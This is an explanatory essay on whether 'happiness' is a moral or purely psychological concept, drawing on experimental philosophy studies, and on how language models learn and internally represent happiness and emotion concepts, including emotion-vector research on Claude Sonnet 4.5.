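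Study 2 tested whether morality affects judgments of happiness because people don't want to credit a bad person with something good. The 125 participants first watched a short lecture on research linking happiness either to good things, such as creativity and health, or to bad things, such as selfishness and discrimination. Agreement that happiness is a good thing was 6.69 out of 7 after the positive lecture and 5.23 after the negative one, but the effect of morality didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Across both lectures, the average happiness rating was 6.27 for the good agent and 3.88 for the bad one. This counts against the explanation, though not decisively, because people who rate happiness at 5.23 still think it is good and may not want to grant it to a bad person.

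Study 3 compared two bad agents. The 201 participants rated a violent white supremacist happier (5.74) than a shallow person who lies and uses others to get ahead (5.23). This counts against both the reluctance explanation, in which dislike lowers the ratings, and a simple moral condition, because both predict a lower rating for the worse person. Phillips and colleagues suggest that something like a meaningful life may matter instead, since the white supremacist's life is at least organized around a purpose. They also mention that readers may have imagined the white supremacist as having less remorse, in which case feelings would explain the difference.

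Study 4 tested whether people think that bad agents feel worse. In the first part, 203 participants rated either whether the agent "is happy" or whether the agent "feels good". Morality changed the ratings of "happy" (6.59 for good agents, 5.87 for bad) but hardly changed the ratings of "feels good" (6.60 and 6.57). In the second part, 403 participants either rated happiness or showed how the agent felt by picking one of seven faces, from very negative to very positive. Morality significantly affected only the happiness ratings. Those figures combine cheerful and miserable characters, but the poster, which appears to describe the same experiment, gives results for the cheerful ones. For them, the effect on the choice of face was 0.36, just short of significance (*p* = 0.068), compared with 0.97 for "happy". Participants may therefore have thought that the bad agents felt somewhat worse, but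 not by enough to account for the whole gap in happiness ratings.

Study 5 compared morality with things that nobody considers part of happiness, such as money, a comfortable job and an exciting place to live. People may doubt that a poor woman is happy, but only because they assume that she feels bad. If they then learn that she feels wonderful, her poverty should no longer affect their judgment. If morality is part of the concept of happiness, it should still affect their judgment even when they know how a person feels. The 400 participants gave these average happiness ratings.

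| What varied | Feelings described? | Good life | Bad life | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | No | 4.65 | 2.20 | 2.45 |
| Morality | Yes | 6.29 | 4.93 | 1.36 |
| Money, job or location | No | 5.76 | 2.57 | 3.19 |
| Money, job or location | Yes | 6.49 | 6.20 | 0.29 (not significant) |

Describing the agent's feelings removed about 90% of the gap for money, job and location, but less than half of the gap for morality. This is the paper's best evidence for a moral component, but it depends on participants believing these descriptions, and a contented poor person is much more believable than a contented child abuser.

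### Dual character concepts

Phillips and colleagues suggest that happiness may be a dual character concept, a concept with two sets of criteria, one descriptive and one evaluative. Their example is "scientist". A physics professor who runs experiments and publishes theories but has no interest in the truth is clearly a scientist in one sense. People also tend to say that, in a deeper sense, she isn't truly a scientist. A curious child with no training might be a scientist only in the deeper sense. Earlier work had found the same pattern for "friend", "soldier", "poem" and "love".

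For happiness, the descriptive criteria would be good feeling and satisfaction, and the evaluative criterion would be some deeper value that the person's life has to embody. The poisoner would then be happy in one sense and not truly happy in another, which could explain why her ratings fall without reaching the bottom of the scale. Neither the pleasure reading nor the flourishing reading would then fully describe the word. Phillips and colleagues offer this as a direction for research and don't think psychologists should change their definition to match.

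A concept of happiness that included being a good person would be awkward to use for comparisons. In *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) ask what it would mean to say that one person is happier than another. The first person might feel better, be morally better, or both, and the listener couldn't tell which. People might still have such a concept, since many ordinary words are inconveniently vague, but this problem raises the question of why they would.

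### Two thirds of participants rate both agents the same

Kneer and Haybron's main argument comes from the raw data of Study 1. They circulated the paper as a working paper in 2023 and still cited it without naming a journal in 2024, so it may not have passed peer review.

They first point out that participants did call the bad agents happy, with average ratings of about 5.5, well above the midpoint of 4. Plato and Aristotle held that wicked people cannot be happy at all, so a drop from "very happy" to "fairly happy" is far too small to support that view.

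Among participants who read both versions of a story, about 67 per cent gave the good agent and the bad agent exactly the same rating, so the whole difference came from the other third. If these proportions hold for the participants whose ratings produced the averages of 6.48 and 5.63, that third must have rated the bad agent about 2.6 points lower on average (0.85 ÷ 0.33). That would take the bad agent from near the top of the scale to around the middle.

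This minority's reasons are less clear. The proportion who rated both agents equally was about 80 per cent for the nurse, 60 per cent for the janitor and 50 per cent for the uncle. That order is strange if participants were responding to moral badness, because the nurse kills children and the janitor only steals from them. Kneer and Haybron found a likely reason in participants' written explanations. People who rated the uncle as less happy often called him sick or deluded, and one happiness expert wrote that the story "makes it feel like Garrett is secretly unhappy". Several participants pointed out that the janitor seems to be an alcoholic. These participants apparently lowered their ratings because they didn't believe the agent was as mentally well as described.

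A reader named Gualtiero proposed this explanation before the data existed, in a comment on *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted*. Gualtiero argued that being ethical tends to make people feel satisfied, so someone's ethics can reasonably be treated as evidence of how they feel. Morality would then affect judgements of happiness roughly as poverty does, without being part of the concept.

Two details in the original paper suggest the same thing. Phillips and colleagues themselves sorted the explanations, and about 48 per cent said that the agents had different states of mind, while about 22 per cent said that morality was directly relevant. The effect also became stronger when they put back the participants who had rejected the description of the agent's feelings. In the group that read both versions, the test statistic for morality nearly tripled, from 49 to 134, though the sample grew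 by only half. The effect was therefore probably largest among people who didn't believe the wrongdoer was content.

But the 67 per cent could overstate how many people have a purely psychological concept. Someone who sees two stories with identical descriptions of feelings may give identical ratings just to be consistent. A seven-point scale also can't show small differences, and many of the good agents were already rated near the top.

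### Contented slaveholders and warriors

For their own experiment, Kneer and Haybron needed wrongdoers whose peace of mind readers would find believable, so they chose people who mistreat outsiders in societies that approve of it. In the first pair of stories, Simon is a plantation owner in the American South in the early 1800s whose slaves live in harsh conditions and often suffer cruelty, and Bernard is a doctor in the same region who has cured many people. Both have a close family, a rich social life and interesting hobbies. They are cheerful, satisfied and untroubled, and they sleep soundly. The second pair contrasts Joron, a thirteenth-century warrior who tortures captives, with Tunkur, a trader who treats outsiders with respect and shows mercy in battle.

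Each of the 164 participants read one pair and rated both men. They judged the wrongdoers to be much worse people (*d* = 1.85) but only slightly less happy (*d* = 0.35). The wrongdoers' average happiness rating was close to 6. About four in five participants gave both men the same happiness rating, and more religious participants were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so.

Kneer and Haybron then described two uses of "happy", one that refers only to a positive state of mind and one that also requires being a moral person, and asked participants which they considered more appropriate. Again, about four in five chose the purely psychological use. Phillips, Nyholm and Liao had avoided such direct questions because they doubted that people know how they make these judgements, but here the direct question and the ratings gave nearly the same proportions.

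The materials may make the effect look smaller than it is. The slaveholder takes "great pleasure in everyday activities", while the doctor only "takes pleasure in many everyday activities", so the slaveholder seems to feel slightly better. This may partly explain why the effect was smaller for the plantation pair (0.23) than for the warrior pair (0.44). Participants could also record their moral disapproval in a separate question, unlike in the 2017 studies. If some participants in the 2017 studies used the happiness rating to express disapproval, adding the separate question would have reduced the effect. That would help explain the difference between the experiments, but it wouldn't support a moral component in the concept.

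Phillips and his co-authors report that norms affect judgements of happiness, and so do other researchers. Kneer and Haybron group several later papers with theirs, including two from 2021. *Feeling the Right Way*, by Rodrigo Díaz and Kevin Reuter, concerns emotion concepts in general and norms that need not be moral. *Happiness Is from the Soul*, by Fan Yang, Joshua Knobe and Yarrow Dunham, investigates the origins of the happiness concept in children. Evidence from children could matter for the dispute, because an effect that appears early is unlikely to come from philosophical views about virtue. An early effect wouldn't rule out that children also expect bad people to feel bad.

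### The good life

In *The folk concept of the good life* (2024), Kneer and Haybron show that their participants took morality into account. Their position would be weaker if participants had ignored it. Kneer and Haybron gave 283 Americans the slaveholder and warrior stories and a new one about a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country. Participants rated whether each man is happy, is doing well and leads a good life.

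Bad character lowered ratings of "leads a good life" by about one standard deviation (*d* = 1.02), compared with 0.36 for "happy" and 0.43 for "doing well". Those two small effects came from roughly a quarter of participants. Only about a third rated the two men the same on "leads a good life". The same people, reading the same stories, applied a strong moral standard to "leads a good life" and little or none to "happy" and "doing well".

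"Good life" means more than "morally good life", however. On average, participants rated the goodness of the wrongdoers' lives around the midpoint, well above their very low ratings of the wrongdoers' characters. Kneer and Haybron conclude that ordinary speakers take a good life to include whatever matters in a life, both morality and well-being. This is close to the flourishing reading, and it suggests that English speakers have the idea but don't usually express it with the word "happy". All the participants lived in the United States, and Kneer and Haybron warn that near-equivalents of "good" in other languages may differ in meaning.

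### How much of the moral component survives

The evidence favours a mostly psychological concept of happiness. When the wrongdoer's contentment is believable, about 75 to 80 per cent of participants ignore his morals in judging whether he is happy. Even in the original experiments, the average rating for a poisoner, thief or abuser was on the happy side of the scale. This fits the finding by Reuter and colleagues that judgements of happiness depend mostly on good feeling.

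Some speakers may still use "happy" partly as a moral term. About one in five chose the moral use when Kneer and Haybron described it to them. That answer is hard to explain by an assumption that bad people are secretly miserable, because the question stipulated a positive state of mind. Phillips and colleagues' results are consistent with a minority of about this size, plus a second group who only doubt that bad people feel good. No experiment has cleanly separated the two groups.

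In Study 5, participants who knew only how the characters behaved rated the happiness of the good ones at 4.65 and that of the bad ones at 2.20. For a model that learns from text, these ratings may matter more than the dispute about the concept. Writers probably also assume that good people are happier, just as they probably assume that cheerful people are satisfied. Ordinary text would then link goodness and happiness closely even if no speaker's concept of happiness had a moral condition, and a model could show a moral effect just by reproducing that link. The informative test, as in Study 5, is whether the effect persists once the story describes how the person feels.

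## How a concept of happiness is learned from text, and what it means for it to track one thing

In pretraining, a model has to predict text that has no labels for which characters are happy. It will form something like a concept of happiness only if that improves its predictions, and the same is true of distinguishing the four readings. In ordinary stories, having the concept improves predictions far more than distinguishing the readings does.

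### How predicting words rewards a concept of happiness

Suppose a training passage reads "Maya got the job and Tom didn't. At dinner, one of them kept humming. It was", and the next word is "Maya". A model that has learned only which words tend to occur together might give "Maya" a probability of 0.5. To do better, a model has to use the fact that applicants generally want the job, infer that Maya is probably in a good mood, attribute that mood to her and not to Tom, and connect it to the humming. It might then give "Maya" a probability of 0.9.

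The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. Here, raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the penalty from 0.69 to 0.11. Training adjusts the model's settings to reduce this penalty, so over many such passages, even if none contains the word "happy", it strengthens whatever computations track who is happy and how happy people behave.

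A model can also reduce the penalty by memorizing text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) illustrates pretraining with Tolstoy's famous sentence about happy and unhappy families, from which a model learns that "way" follows "in its own". The model could predict "way" by remembering the sentence, without representing anything about what makes families happy.

An experiment with the board game Othello gives better evidence that prediction can lead a model to represent facts that its text never states. In the experiment, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves. A probe could read from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited that activity, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Researchers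 later found that the model also relies partly on a collection of shortcuts. Othello is also an easy case, because the moves determine the board exactly, while events in a story are only a rough guide to a character's mood.

Shai and colleagues trained models on sequences generated by a process with hidden states, and the models' internal activity came to encode how probable each hidden state was. A character's happiness is roughly this kind of hidden state, since it affects what the character says and does next. But distinguishing two hidden states doesn't improve a model's predictions if the same text would follow from both.

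### Why text barely penalizes merging the readings

When Maya gets the job, she presumably feels good, thinks better of her life, has something she wanted, and has achieved something. Any one of these would help a model predict that she hums.

Suppose that the four readings agree in 98 per cent of the passages that bear on somebody's happiness. A merged concept could apply when all four readings apply, not apply when none does, and give an arbitrary answer when they disagree. It would differ from any of the four readings in at most 2 per cent of passages, so the other 98 per cent can't be evidence for any reading over the merged concept.

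Even in the 2 per cent, the penalty for merging may be small. Suppose writers describe people who feel good but dislike their lives as "happy" 70 per cent of the time, and a model with a merged concept predicts 50 per cent. The average extra penalty is

0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.08

per case, or about 0.0016 when averaged over all the passages. Working out that Maya was the one humming saved 0.59 on a single word.

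The same problem arises when feeling and satisfaction come in degrees. Suppose a writer's readiness to say "happy" equals *w*₁ × feeling + *w*₂ × satisfaction, plus noise, and somebody tries to estimate the two weights by regression. If feeling and satisfaction correlate at *r*, the variance of each estimated weight is larger than it would be for uncorrelated features by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *r*²)

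If feeling and satisfaction have a correlation of 0.9 in the text, the variance of each estimated weight is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so it would take about 5.3 times as many passages to estimate each weight equally well. The sum of the weights is much easier to estimate than the difference between them. With both features on the same scale, the variance for the difference is (1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*) times the variance for the sum, which is 19 times at a correlation of 0.9. It would therefore be easy to learn from the text that "happy" has something to do with feeling and satisfaction together, but hard to learn which matters more.

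A language model isn't a two-variable regression, and nobody has measured how often the readings agree in training text. Both the 98 per cent and the 0.9 are assumptions. Researchers have, however, often measured how closely the readings correlate in people.

### How closely the readings correlate in people

In *What distinguishes life satisfaction from emotional wellbeing?*, Fors Connolly and Gärling (2024) surveyed a representative sample of Swedes and analysed 974 complete responses. Life satisfaction correlated at 0.63 with emotional well-being, which they measured by how often people had felt various emotions in the past week. They report that correlations in earlier research ranged from 0.40 to 0.90.

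Measurement error explains some of that spread. Replication Index's *Homo Hedonimus* (2022), a review of sixty years of studies, describes two errors with opposite effects. People who see everything about themselves in a good light give high ratings on both measures, which inflates the correlation, while errors peculiar to each rater weaken it. The review estimates the true correlation at 0.7, give or take 0.2, so the balance of good and bad feeling would account for about half of the variation in life satisfaction. Culture may also matter, since the uncorrected correlation in one international survey ranged from 0.57 in West Germany to 0.20 in Nigeria.

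Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, measured pleasure, life satisfaction and flourishing in three online samples totalling 1,213 people. They measured desire in only two of the samples, and in two they used a happiness questionnaire that doesn't define "happiness". The table gives the correlations between these measures, corrected for random measurement error.

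| | Pleasure | Life satisfaction | Desire | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.79 | | | |
| Desire | 0.71 | 0.77 | | |
| Flourishing | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | |
| Undefined "happiness" | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

These correlations are enough to calculate a regression that Margolis and colleagues did not report, which predicts undefined happiness from the four readings. The weights are about 0.47 for pleasure, 0.23 for desire, 0.18 for life satisfaction and 0.06 for flourishing. Pleasure ranks first, as it did in the vignette experiments of Reuter and colleagues. But the weights are unstable. If the correlation between undefined happiness and life satisfaction were 0.81 instead of 0.78, the weight for life satisfaction would rise from 0.18 to 0.30.

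The figures for desire and flourishing probably overstate how closely those conceptions correlate with the others. To measure desire, Margolis and colleagues had people list the six things they most wanted in life and rate how far they believed they were fulfilling each one. Happiness was among the most common desires, so some of the correlation is built into the measure. This measure and the flourishing questionnaire also relied on self-reports, which miss what people don't know about their own lives.

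Even so, none of these correlations reaches 0.9, and the readings differ in people's lives much more often than the 98 per cent example assumes. If two measures follow a bivariate normal distribution and correlate at 0.7, about a quarter of people are above the median on one and below it on the other. But most of those people are near the middle on at least one measure, and a writer might not remark on the mismatch. A passage also helps to separate feeling from satisfaction only if it gives information about both. "She was beaming" gives no information about satisfaction, so a model will infer the level that usually goes with beaming.

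### Text that describes the difference

Some writing does give both. Novels often describe people who get what they wanted and find they are miserable. Advice columnists answer letters from readers who have a good job and a kind husband and can't understand why they feel flat. Philosophers have discussed the experience machine at length, and psychologists explain how their measures of mood and life satisfaction differ. Margolis and colleagues describe three cases: an underachiever who loves sitcoms, a self-flagellating monk satisfied with a painful life, and a beloved genius who feels she has fallen far short.

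Writers may seek out cases where the conceptions of happiness disagree, because they make better stories. If a training text contained ten million passages about people's happiness and only 2 per cent described such cases, that would still be 200,000 passages. Models learn many facts that appear far less often than that.

Research on other concepts suggests that models can use this kind of information. An ordinary mop has an absorbent end, was made for wiping floors, and is used for wiping floors, so these features nearly always appear together in text. In an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 vignettes that varied such features separately. Its judgements about what counted as a mop or a pencil resembled people's. An object's physical structure and use mattered more than its maker's purpose. Musker and Pavlick are cautious about what this implies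 for the model's inner workings, but the answers show that it had not simply merged the features.

A capable model can therefore probably learn each reading of happiness and the loose everyday sense of the word. It is most likely to merge them when it has little information, as in a short passage that mentions only a smile.

### Three questions about one word

Claims that a model "understands happiness as pleasure" can mean at least three things.

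One possibility is that the word "happy" by itself evokes the pleasure reading, so without further instructions the model applies it mainly based on how people feel. Cases where different conceptions of happiness imply different answers can test this, provided that the prompt doesn't define the word.

A model's ability to represent each reading when asked does not show which one it uses by default. For example, an experimenter could give the model the definition of life satisfaction and ask whether John the physicist has it, and the model might do this perfectly for all four readings whichever one is its default. Similarly, a philosopher who can explain hedonism and Aristotle's view equally well may use "happy" at home just as everyone else does.

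The reading that guides a model's actions, if any, may differ from the one its ordinary use of the word follows. For example, an assistant that plans activities for a care home might be told to make the residents happier. It might write a good essay on all four readings and describe a cheerful but dissatisfied resident as happy, yet choose activities by their effect on the home's satisfaction survey because that is the measure it has. Its actions would then follow the life-satisfaction reading, although its ordinary use of the word doesn't.

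Goldstein and Levinstein similarly distinguish a system's internal representations from its dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but consider the evidence on action inconclusive because it is unclear whether the models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. If a model's choices shift with small changes in wording, perhaps no conception of happiness guides them.

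### What makes a concept about one thing

Philosophers disagree about what gives a concept its content, and this affects what would count as evidence about a model. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) connect the issue to practical decisions, since people who rely on AI presuppose that it can track features they care about, such as creditworthiness. Happiness would be another such feature for a system that gives advice or allocates care.

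On a dispositional account, a concept's content depends on which cases the model would apply it to. This account is the closest to the idea of tracking and makes the question testable, but it has trouble with mistakes. If a model calls a grieving widow happy because the story mentions a party, the account needs a way to treat that answer as an error rather than as part of what the concept means.

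Causal and informational accounts focus instead on what activates the model's internal state. Goldstein and Levinstein explain the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict version, on which a state carries the information that something is true only if it is certain to be true given the state and suitable background conditions. Looser versions require only that the state make it more probable. Suppose that when a model's happiness state is active, the character feels good 95 per cent of the time and is satisfied 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for each in general. The state then carries information about both feeling and satisfaction on the looser versions, but about neither on the strict one.

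The state's history may help settle what it tracks. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) discusses a proposal by Coelho Mollo and Millière that requires an internal state to stand in the right causal and informational relations to the world and to have a selection history that gives it the function of carrying that information. Training is a kind of selection, because it keeps what reduces the penalty. But if tracking feeling would have reduced the penalty almost as much as tracking satisfaction, this history doesn't clearly favour either, and any reason to choose between them would have to come from the passages that separate the two.

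On a third account, a concept's content is its role in inference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that this role consists in how a model's internal states relate to each other, so nobody can determine it from the architecture, the training data or the objective. For happiness, the relevant evidence would be what a model infers from "she is happy" and what would make it withdraw that description. It might infer that she smiles a lot, that she wouldn't change her life, or that she got what she wanted.

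Deference accounts make the content of a model's concept depend on human speakers. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives the standard example of people who never met Shakespeare but can refer to him because their community's use of the name is causally connected to him. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to models. The words in a model's training text have a history of human use that connects them to things in the world, and the model's words may inherit that connection even if the model can't identify those things. "Happy" in a model's output would then mean whatever it means in English, and a model that applied it strangely would be making mistakes about happiness.

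Several philosophers doubt that models can borrow meanings so easily. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that Saul Kripke, one of the founders of this tradition, thought a speaker must intend to use a word as others do. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) raises the same requirement, which reintroduces the question of whether models have intentions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that models don't belong to a linguistic community in the relevant sense, because membership would enable them to engage in cooperative speech, which they cannot do. By contrast, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a view on which adjusting one's use of words to human patterns is enough to count as deference. It credits this view to Patrick Butlin, whose *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*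 (2021) argues that bare language models cannot understand human languages because they perform only linguistic tasks, but that chatbots could share human concepts.

Deference also works less well for "happy" than for "Shakespeare", a name whose history leads back to one man. Speakers have used "happy" for luck, for good moods and for satisfaction, so a model that defers to them inherits their disagreements about what the word means.

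The four accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same model. The findings in this table are invented, but they are consistent with each other, because the internal state a researcher examines may be only one of several influences on the model's answers.

| Account | Finding about the model | What "happy" is about |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions to apply it | Calls cheerful but dissatisfied people happy, and satisfied but gloomy people unhappy | Pleasure |
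| What activates it | The internal state responds most reliably to a wish coming true | Desire |
| Role in inference | Concludes from "she is happy" that she would change little about her life | Life satisfaction |
| Deference to speakers | Learned the word from English text | Whatever English speakers mean, which is mostly good feeling |

The dispositional evidence is the most useful for predicting what the model will say about a new case. Judging whether what it said is true seems to require something like deference, because users will take "you'll be happier" in the ordinary English sense. The relevance of internal activity depends partly on whether the model's answers rely on the state in question.

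### When the answer is a blend, and when there is no answer

A model can learn a definite concept of happiness even if its training text doesn't favor one conception over another. Training starts from random settings, so of two models trained on the same text, one could consistently count the cheerful but dissatisfied John as happy while the other consistently doesn't.

"A blend" is the right verdict when several features each change the model's use of the word while the others stay fixed, and do so in a stable way. Suppose a model calls a character happy with these probabilities, and they hold up across different stories and wordings:

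| | Satisfied with life | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Feels good | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Feels bad | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Feeling good raises the probability by 0.60 or 0.65, and satisfaction raises it by 0.25 or 0.30. The concept therefore tracks both, but feeling more strongly. This mixed pattern is a definite fact about the model, although it matches none of the four readings.

An average of 0.70 can also arise in other ways. The model might output "happy" almost always when the question is about someone's week and much less often when it is about someone's life. The word would then have two fairly pure senses, and a researcher who averaged over the contexts would mistake them for a blend. The model might also reproduce disagreement among writers, outputting "happy" in 70 per cent of its answers because 70 per cent of writers would use the word.

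Psychologists face a similar choice in interpreting their data. Margolis and colleagues found that a single general factor accounts for much of what their measures share, but the measures still relate differently to other traits. Open-mindedness, for example, correlated at 0.45 with flourishing but only 0.07 with life satisfaction. *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* argues that naming the shared variation doesn't explain what it is. Margolis and colleagues add that combining the measures into one score is itself a philosophical position, a kind of pluralism. A model with a blended concept would in effect apply a pluralism of this kind, with weights that nobody chose. That makes little difference where the readings agree, but a search for extreme scores can find cases where correlated measures disagree.

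The conclusion that there is "no fact of the matter" needs stronger evidence. It fits a model whose verdicts on separating cases flip with irrelevant details, such as a character's name or the order of two sentences, with no pattern that context explains. It could also fit a model like the invented one above, if the accounts of content conflict and there is no reason to prefer one for the purpose at hand. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a more general possibility, that language models may differ so much from familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how existing mental concepts apply to them. People would then have to decide how to extend those concepts. These possibilities don't justify the conclusion before the model has been tested on separating cases.

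## How language models represent happiness internally

Evidence about what a model's concept of happiness tracks can come from its internal activity as well as from its answers about cases where conceptions of happiness disagree. Researchers have found directions in the internal activity for good and bad sentiment and for many named emotions, including "happy". These findings don't establish that models understand happiness as a pleasant feeling, mainly because the researchers only looked for feelings.

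### From a sentiment neuron to a sentiment direction

The earliest well-known result of this kind is in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), for which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a neural network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. As *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019) recounts, a single unit in the network distinguished positive reviews from negative ones. The network classified reviews as well as the best systems trained specifically for that task. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote recognizably favourable or unfavourable reviews.

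A favourable review of a vacuum cleaner, however, shows at most that the buyer is happy with the product, which is little evidence of how happy the buyer is in general.

Later language models spread sentiment over many units. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges and colleagues found that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of models and tasks, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. When they removed this direction from a model's activity while it classified sentences from film reviews, the model lost 76 per cent of its above-chance accuracy. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time on a two-way choice, for example, would fall to about 60 per cent.

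Nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction only at commas. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model was apparently using it to store a summary of the preceding words. Information about happiness may therefore not be located at the word "happy" or any other emotional word.

### 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study so far is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic. They looked for separate directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's models. The words include "happy", "blissful", "content", "satisfied" and "fulfilled".

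The model itself wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. The prompt specified a character "who is feeling" the emotion and banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. The model had to convey the emotion through behaviour, body language, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances.

The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity. They skipped the first 49 tokens of each story, since the emotion might not be apparent yet, and averaged over the rest. If *m*ₑ is the average activity over all stories for emotion *e*, and *m* is the average across all the emotions, the first version of the emotion vector is

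*v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m*

Subtracting *m* removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. Some differences unrelated to emotion remained, so the model also wrote dialogues with no emotional content at all. The researchers found the main directions *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on along which activity varied in those dialogues, enough of them to account for half of the variation, and removed them from each emotion vector:

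*v*ₑ − Σ (*v*ₑ · *p*ₖ) *p*ₖ

They mostly used vectors from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

Several checks suggest that these vectors represent more than particular words. The "happy" vector was active when a user mentioned their daughter's first steps, although the message contained no emotion word. In early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion gave similar readings at the emotion word, but in late layers the reading for the negated version fell to nearly zero.

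Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to see how the 171 vectors are arranged. This method finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The first component accounted for 26 per cent of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, positions on this component correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people rated the emotion. The second component accounted for 15 per cent of the variance and correlated at 0.66 with arousal.

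Sofroniew and colleagues call these findings unsurprising. They expect that applying a much simpler program to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might reveal similar structure. They present the arrangement as a sanity check on the vectors.

### Where "happy", "satisfied" and "fulfilled" lie

The "happy" vector seems to represent a lively, pleasant mood. The five next tokens whose probability it raises most are "excited", "excitement", "exciting" and the fragments "happ" and "celeb". When the researchers added this vector to the model's activity and had the model complete a sentence about how an unspecified man feels, it described him as "absolutely elated and joyful". With the "calm" vector, it described him as "calm and content".

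"Fulfilled" lies at the low-intensity end of the arousal component, near "nostalgic", while "enthusiastic" lies at the high-intensity end. The researchers also sorted the vectors into ten clusters, which Claude named, and the words closest to the different readings of happiness fell into different clusters.

| Word | Cluster | Some other members |
|---|---|---|
| happy | Exuberant Joy | blissful, cheerful, ecstatic, excited, pleased |
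| content | Peaceful Contentment | at ease, calm, relaxed, safe, serene |
| satisfied, fulfilled | Compassionate Gratitude | grateful, hopeful, kind, loving, relieved |
| unhappy | Despair and Shame | guilty, lonely, miserable, sad, worthless |

The clusters are too crude to show that the model separates happiness as good feeling from satisfaction with life, even if they seem to at first. The method puts every vector into exactly one of ten clusters, so two similar vectors can end up in different ones. Sofroniew and colleagues also tried other numbers of clusters. "Satisfied" is in the same cluster as "sympathetic" and "sentimental", which have little to do with judging one's life, and it can also describe how a person feels after a meal.

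The intensity of "happy" is more informative, though it isn't evidence about satisfaction either. Claude's "happy" vector seems to match the North American tendency to identify happiness with excitement rather than serenity. One reason might be that writers who have to show happiness in one paragraph without naming it will think of laughter and whistling before quiet contentment.

### Bliss and the model's preferences

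Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether emotion vectors affect what the model says it prefers. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities, from collaborating with a human to planning a terrorist attack, and asked the model to choose between every pair. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used to rank chess players. They then measured how active each emotion vector was while the model read each description.

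Activation along the "blissful" vector correlated at 0.71 with an activity's preference score, and activation along the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Across all the emotions, the more pleasant the emotion, the more positively its vector correlated with preference (*r* = 0.76). Vectors for calmer emotions also tended to correlate positively with preference.

The correlation has many exceptions. Openly admitting uncertainty or error had the highest preference score of any activity (2,885) but hardly activated "blissful" (0.004). Working on something "genuinely boring" activated "blissful" much more (0.023) but scored only 1,159.

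Steering gave causal evidence that the vectors affect the model's preferences. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read certain activities raised their Elo scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Under the standard Elo formula, a 212-point gain would raise an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated rival from 50 to about 77 per cent. Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of steering was strongly correlated with the vector's original correlation (*r* = 0.85).

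However, the steering was strong enough to change how the model interpreted the activities. In a separate check, the researchers asked it to describe defrauding elderly people of their savings. With the "blissful" vector at strength 0.3, the model called this delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it no longer mentioned fraud and described brightening someone's day. So part of the increase may come from the model responding to a nicer activity than the one in the prompt.

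These preferences are also the assistant's own, and a model could choose pleasant activities for itself while using "happy" to mean something else when it describes people. The experiment shows that pleasantness affects at least some of the model's choices, but it did not test which people the model would call happy. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that none of this shows whether language models feel anything.

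### Replications in smaller and open models

The valence result has held up well in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Google DeepMind's Gemma-4-E4B. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had each model write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then repeated the extraction in both models on both sets of stories. The first component correlated with human ratings of valence at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. These are the highest values across dozens of layers, so they somewhat overstate the correlation.

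The two models reach those values at different depths. In Apertus, the correlation is near zero for the first half of the layers and then rises sharply. In Gemma, it is strong early and falls after about layer 16 of 42. A researcher who examined only one depth for every model could therefore miss the valence structure in one of them.

Treating valence as a single direction also overlooks differences between layers. In Apertus, the direction that best matched human valence ratings changed from layer to layer, and when the model read its own stories, no two layers' directions had a cosine similarity above 0.49 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). A steering vector taken from one layer might therefore have little effect at another. Van der Ben and colleagues raise this as an open question but did no steering themselves.

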